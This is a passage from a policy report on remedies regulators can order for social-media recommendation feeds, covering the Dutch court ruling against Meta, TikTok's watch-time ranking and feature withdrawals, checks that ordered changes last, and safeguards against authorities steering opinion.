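Companies will also build their systems to pass the test the regulator publishes. For example, a company might halve the number of videos labelled "dieting" and replace them with videos that give the same advice but are labelled "wellness". The regulator can publish the threshold but keep the test topics secret, and it should have people watch a sample of the replacement videos instead of relying on the company's labels.

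## Ordering changes and keeping control afterwards

Once the invented app's "not interested" button has failed to meet the regulator's threshold, the regulator has to choose a remedy. Heavier remedies take more away from the company, and sometimes from users who liked the app as it was, so it makes sense to start with the lightest one that has a realistic chance of working.

| Remedy, lightest first | On the invented app | Result that would show it worked |
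|---|---|---|
| Better explanation | The app says how much one press changes | Users can predict what a press will do |
| Working control | The button acts as a filter | Dieting videos fall by at least half for 30 days |
| Feed without profiling | A switch on the home screen that stays where the user left it | People who choose this feed still have it a month later, unless they switched back |
| Changed default | Autoplay starts switched off | Fewer people watch past the limits they set |
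| Changed ranking objective | Watch time leaves the formula | Fewer people get more than half of their feed on one topic |
| Withdrawal of a feature | The app stops holding back likes to release in a burst | The feature is gone and nothing else does the same job |

### Explanations and controls

Explanations cost little to provide, but they can backfire. Gamba and colleagues cite research on robo-advisers, websites that invest people's savings automatically, which found that explanations firms introduced to meet legal requirements sometimes made users trust the advice more without understanding it better. Companies can also neglect their explanations. Fabbri's doctoral thesis records that Facebook's page on how it selects notifications appeared blank before an update on 24 March 2025. An explanation is a good remedy when the only fault is a misleading label, but it does little for users who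 understand how the feed works and still can't change it.

Making a control work does more, provided someone measures the right result. TikTok's 2025 risk report describes "dispersion" models, which stop the feed from recommending a run of similar videos on themes that are allowed but may cause problems when repeated. Isola (2026) points out in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok supported its "medium" rating of the remaining risk with figures on videos it had removed for breaking its rules. Dispersion acts on videos that don't break the rules, so those figures can't show whether dispersion works. TikTok also measured its user tools by how many people adopted them. Isola would instead measure how often and for how long people get harmful runs of similar videos, and an order should name that result.

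### The Dutch ruling on Meta

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to fix the control that lets people choose a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram had been switching them back to the profiled one. According to *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026), the court did not accept that moving from one part of an app to another was a deliberate decision to switch back. It considered that making people choose again every time they opened the app caused "choice fatigue" and infringed their autonomy, contrary to both Article 25 and the Act's rules on recommender systems.

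The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) sets out the two orders, and anyone with a phone can check whether Meta complies with them. Meta had to keep a user's choice when they changed sections or reopened the app, and to make the choice directly and easily accessible on specified screens.

Meta had said it would need six to twelve months. The court gave it two weeks, and a higher court then postponed enforcement until the end of December. Most Dutch users got the change on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling and in about half the shortest time Meta had asked for. About 4% had to wait until at least mid-March while, according to Meta, it fixed bugs. The two-week deadline was unrealistic, and so was much of Meta's estimate. An authority that can't judge such estimates could ask for the engineering plan behind them.

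The penalty was €100,000 a day up to €5 million, a limit Meta would have reached after 50 days. The appeal court thought this was too weak an incentive and doubled the limit, but it refused the €100 million requested by the claimant, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. When the limit is fixed, a company can work out what ignoring the order will cost.

The appeal court also rejected a complaint that users wouldn't recognise a small downward arrow as the way to the other feed. The court thought it plausible that they would, though a test with a few dozen users would have been better evidence. Bits of Freedom had complained too that choosing the feed without profiling removed useful functions, but the courts didn't deal with this because the group had not attached a claim to it. A company can therefore obey an order to offer an alternative and still make that alternative unattractive.

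Before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped its challenge to the finding itself, but it still disputes the finding and has taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court.

### Do people use a feed without profiling?

The only figure for TikTok comes from a Commission official, who said that 0.2% of users choose the feed without profiling. The Commission seems unsure how people use these options, since Fabbri reports that in August 2025 it sought outside experts to find out how often users switch to this feed, give explicit feedback or change other settings. Fabbri leaves open whether people will use better controls once they have them.

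The Dutch ruling makes it possible to test whether the old design put people off the feed without profiling. Dutch users have had a lasting choice of feed since January 2026, but Meta has not had to change the design elsewhere in the EU. Meta could report the share of users on the feed without profiling in the Netherlands and Belgium, before and after January. If the share rose in the Netherlands but not in Belgium, the old design probably did put people off. The 4% who stayed on the old version for longer are a weaker comparison, because people whose apps had bugs may differ from the rest.

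It is also unclear what the option changes for people who choose it. In the experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X, switching to a date-ordered feed changed what people saw but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes. However, researchers assigned those people to the feed, and people who seek out the setting may react differently. A feed without profiling also need not be in date order. It could show everyone the same popular videos, which might include many about dieting.

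The option can be useful even if few people choose it. If 2% of the invented app's users did, it would serve 200,000 people, but it wouldn't protect the other 98%.

### Changed defaults

A default affects everyone who never opens the settings. Gamba and colleagues cite a study of robo-advisers in which investors who had previously held only shares kept the service's default of 50% in shares. First-time users were the least likely to change it. People choose investments more deliberately than they choose videos to watch, so defaults may matter even more on a feed.

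In February 2026 the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design* asked for changes of this kind, such as disabling infinite scroll over time and introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night. By contrast, Isola expects that the forthcoming Digital Fairness Act may require companies to give people controls for disabling autoplay and infinite scroll. If only 5% of users ever used such a control, it would help at most 5%, whereas switching the features off by default would also affect the other 95%, including many who like them. An app could instead ask each person once whether they want these features, with neither answer preselected, and save their choice.

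Stricter defaults or outright bans are most likely for children, and companies are resisting them. Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules* reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a law that bars social media companies from giving under-16s access to potentially addictive features.

### Taking out watch time

In November 2026 the Commission went further and said that TikTok should "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content". It also wanted TikTok to base the feed more on users' explicit preferences, make controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* reports that a senior EU official admitted that the Commission was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model.

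The invented app shows why this could work. Under its formula, the dieting video beat the cooking video by 0.85 to 0.63. Without the watch fraction, the scores are:

Dieting: 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05

Cooking: 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03

The cooking video now comes first, although the weight on "not interested" is still 0.5. Keeping watch time and raising that weight to 2 would also put cooking first, by 0.60 to 0.55. The second change is milder because the company keeps watch time, a signal it finds useful.

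Watch time has some merit. Gamba and colleagues describe how YouTube moved from counting clicks to watch time in about 2011 and 2012. Clicks had rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, and a video that people finished was more likely to be worth watching. The change also brought in more advertising, so it is hard to say whose interests it mainly served. Users' behaviour also provides far more data than their ratings. If TikTok dropped watch time and relied on likes, creators might beg for likes, and the feed might get worse for people who never press anything.

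None of the feed experiments described earlier tested a large platform's ranking without watch time, so the Commission's request rests on a plausible mechanism and needs a trial. An order must also specify each use of watch time that has to stop. A company could delete it from the ranking formula but still use it to choose candidates or infer a person's interests. Inspectors can check for this with the thermometer test, by lengthening the watch times in a copy of someone's record.

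If one company stops using watch time while its rivals keep it, it may lose users to them. This is one reason to agree with Dittmer (2026), who calls for binding rules instead of quick fixes for a design that many leading platforms share, in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*. But an industry-wide rule would also spread any mistake to every company, so the trial should come first.

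### Withdrawing a feature

TikTok Lite, a separate version of the app, appeared in France and Spain in April 2024 with a rewards programme that gave users points for watching videos, liking them, following creators and inviting friends. The Commission opened a case on 22 April because TikTok had launched the programme without first submitting a risk assessment, and warned that it intended to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later.

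The European Commission announced on 5 August 2024 that it had made binding TikTok's commitments to withdraw the TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that got round the withdrawal (*TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). A breach of either commitment would immediately count as a breach of the Act. The case took 105 days, whereas the main case against TikTok, which the Commission opened in February 2024, was still open in early December 2026.

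The case went quickly partly because the Commission didn't have to prove that anybody had become addicted. It could point to a missing document and to a programme that "may stimulate addictive behaviour". The programme was also new and separate from the main app, so TikTok gave up little by dropping it. Infinite scroll would be much harder to withdraw. The first commitment is easy to check, but the second is open to dispute, because a scheme of badges for daily viewing might count as getting round the ban.

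Withdrawal suits features like this one, which pay people to keep watching and which few would miss. Withdrawing a feature that many people enjoy takes the option away from all of them, so a regulator should first show that changing the default wouldn't be enough.

### Letting users choose who ranks

All these remedies leave the platform in charge of the ranking. Another idea is to let users choose a separate service, or an AI agent working for them, to rank the videos the platform supplies. Liu and colleagues imagine a person telling an assistant that she wants no emotionally intense content this week, and the assistant dealing with each platform on her behalf. The woman who needs 28 presses to get rid of dieting videos could do it by telling an assistant in one sentence. This would improve tracking, because the system would respond to a reason she had put into words.

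It might also move control from one company to another. Liu and colleagues note that an assistant may offer only one or two options, so the top position could matter even more than in a list, and companies could start sponsoring or bidding for places in the assistant's suggestions. The assistant would also have information about her from many services that no single app could combine.

Gamba and colleagues find precedents in older tools promoted as serving users. In 2011 Adblock Plus, an extension with about 100 million users by one estimate, began letting "acceptable" adverts through by default, and it charged larger advertisers for inclusion. Google later built an advert filter into Chrome, following standards from a coalition it co-founded, although it is the largest seller of the advertising those standards cover. Spam filtering made inboxes much cleaner, but senders lost most of their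 ways to challenge the criteria. The researchers see AI agents going the same way. Many agents connect to other services through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol. The foundation that looks after it has a governing board made up of platform providers, with no formal place for user organisations.

uBlock Origin, an advert blocker that takes no payment for exceptions, is a counterexample in the same history. It still works fully on Firefox and blocks a far wider range of adverts than Chrome's own filter. Tools that serve users can last if they run on a platform that a rival doesn't control. Gamba and colleagues compared only four histories, and they say these can't settle whether cleaner inboxes required the loss of public challenge.

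An authority that opens a feed to outside ranking services should ask each service who pays it and what it optimises for, and make sure users can take their settings elsewhere. Outside services also make it harder to trace the source of a bad recommendation, which might be the platform, the ranking service or the way they connect. Most people would probably never choose a service, so the platform's own ranking would still need supervision.

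### Checking that the change lasts

An ordered change can stop working because models are retrained, creators adapt and companies launch new features. The regulator therefore needs a routine that continues after the order.

The company should first write down a number for the effect it expects. For the invented button, it might predict that among people who press it on a dieting video, dieting videos will fall from 40% of the feed to 20% or less for 30 days. This prediction is about tracking because it specifies which reason the system will respond to and how strongly. TikTok's risk report, by contrast, states only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information". Nobody could prove that statement wrong, because it doesn't specify how much repetition the company tolerates.

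The company should then test the change before and after launch, with inspectors choosing some of the test cases. The tests can use reruns of old feeds before launch and exposure logs afterwards.

Bits of Freedom tried something similar from outside, as *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes. The group worked out in advance what a compliant app might look like, then tested Meta's apps many times. When testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it came from a slow launch, an A/B test, a bug or a refusal to comply. By August the group thought Meta was following all the orders, though it still questioned whether Meta had done so on time. A regulator can remove most of this uncertainty by requiring the company to report which version each group of users has.

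A comparison group shows how much of a shift in the feed the order caused. Suppose dieting videos fall from 60% to 30% of the feed for the heaviest viewers between January and March. Among similar users whom the company randomly kept on the old version, the share falls from 60% to 52% because New Year diets have ended. The order therefore accounts for 22 points of the 30-point fall. This helps with tracing, because holding a person responsible for a result requires knowing which decision produced it.

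Keeping people on a version that the regulator considers harmful is uncomfortable, but the group can be small when the expected effect is large. By the earlier rule of thumb, 100 people per version are enough to detect a fall from 50% to 30% in the share of users shown mostly dieting videos. The regulator can leave children and people who have complained out of this group, and set an end date.

The order should also list events that trigger a new review, such as a monthly test in which the button falls below the threshold, a new video format, or more than 1% of users getting over half their feed on one topic. These triggers help catch a system that once responded to people's wishes but later stopped doing so. The authority and the company should agree on the triggers beforehand, because once something has changed, the company has a reason to call the change minor. The company can just log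 small adjustments to weights, because if every one triggered a review, there would be too many results for anyone to read.

The company should name a responsible person. To meet the strict version of tracing, this person must understand both the ranking and the harm, sign the statement of the expected effect and receive the results. They also need the power to stop a launch. The regulator should name an official who reads the reports, so that outsiders can trace failures of supervision too.

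### When the authority does the steering

The most serious objection is that an authority able to decide which influences are acceptable can itself steer opinion. Feeds carry much of what people see about wars, immigration and the government. An official who can order changes to them could favour some views less visibly than a censor, since few people would notice that a feed had ranked a video slightly lower. Even an order that doesn't mention politics could favour one side. X's ranked feed favoured conservative posts, so an order to drop that ranking would have disadvantaged conservatives more, whatever its purpose. A government could choose a design rule for its political side effects and justify it as user protection. Well-meaning officials can do damage too. An effort to shield unhappy teenagers from videos about sadness might also remove those in which people describe how they recovered.

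Knowing how a feed ranks content can help an authority protect people from influence, but it can also help the authority influence them. This is more than a theoretical worry in China, where the rules on recommendation algorithms require companies both to inform the state about their feeds and to promote officially favoured values.

One reply is that someone already steers the feed. Gamba and colleagues argue that when a company settles a disputed question in technical form, for example by choosing a ranking metric, it makes a political choice and puts it beyond public challenge. This supports democratic control of AI systems, in which the public can contest such choices through open consultation, legal standing for public-interest groups and judicial review. It is a good argument for accountability, but it doesn't show that an accountable government would steer less. A majority may be happy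 with a feed that hides a minority's views. Companies can also use open procedures to oppose rules. The SEC, the US securities regulator, proposed extending its conflict-of-interest rules to investment algorithms, then withdrew the proposal in 2025 after industry opposition.

The objection therefore can't be answered permanently, but safeguards can make abuse harder to commit and easier to detect. The first safeguard is independence from ministers. The EU's arrangement is weaker than it might be in this respect, because the Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, is also a political body that proposes laws. Fabbri mentions pressure from the Trump administration as one possible, though insufficient, explanation for the Commission's caution. In the Dutch case, a private group brought the claim and judges decided it, so no government chose the remedy.

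Courts are the second safeguard. According to IT-Online, TikTok may examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, and any fine must be proportionate. TikTok could then challenge a decision in the EU's courts. Settlements avoid this check, as in the TikTok Lite case, which ended with commitments from TikTok and no court ruling on whether the Commission's concerns were justified.

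The authority should also publish its reasons, which the Commission was slow to do in its cases against TikTok and X. The reasons should include the expected effect of each order and the test results, so that opponents can check them.

The last safeguard is to make rules about design, not viewpoint. One test is whether an order would be worded the same whatever the topic or party. "One press must halve how often the topic appears" passes, because the user picks the topic. "Show fewer videos about sadness" fails, because the order itself names the topic. A limit on repetition falls in between if it applies only to certain themes, as TikTok's dispersion models do, because somebody has to choose the themes.

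Even a rule that passes can affect one political side more than another, so the authority should have the company measure this in the trial and publish the result. If one side loses much more reach, the authority should look for another design that protects users equally well. Remedies that let users choose are also preferable, because requiring a working button gives officials much less influence over what people see than setting a new ranking objective. Heavier orders could expire after two years unless the authority shows with new evidence that they are still needed.
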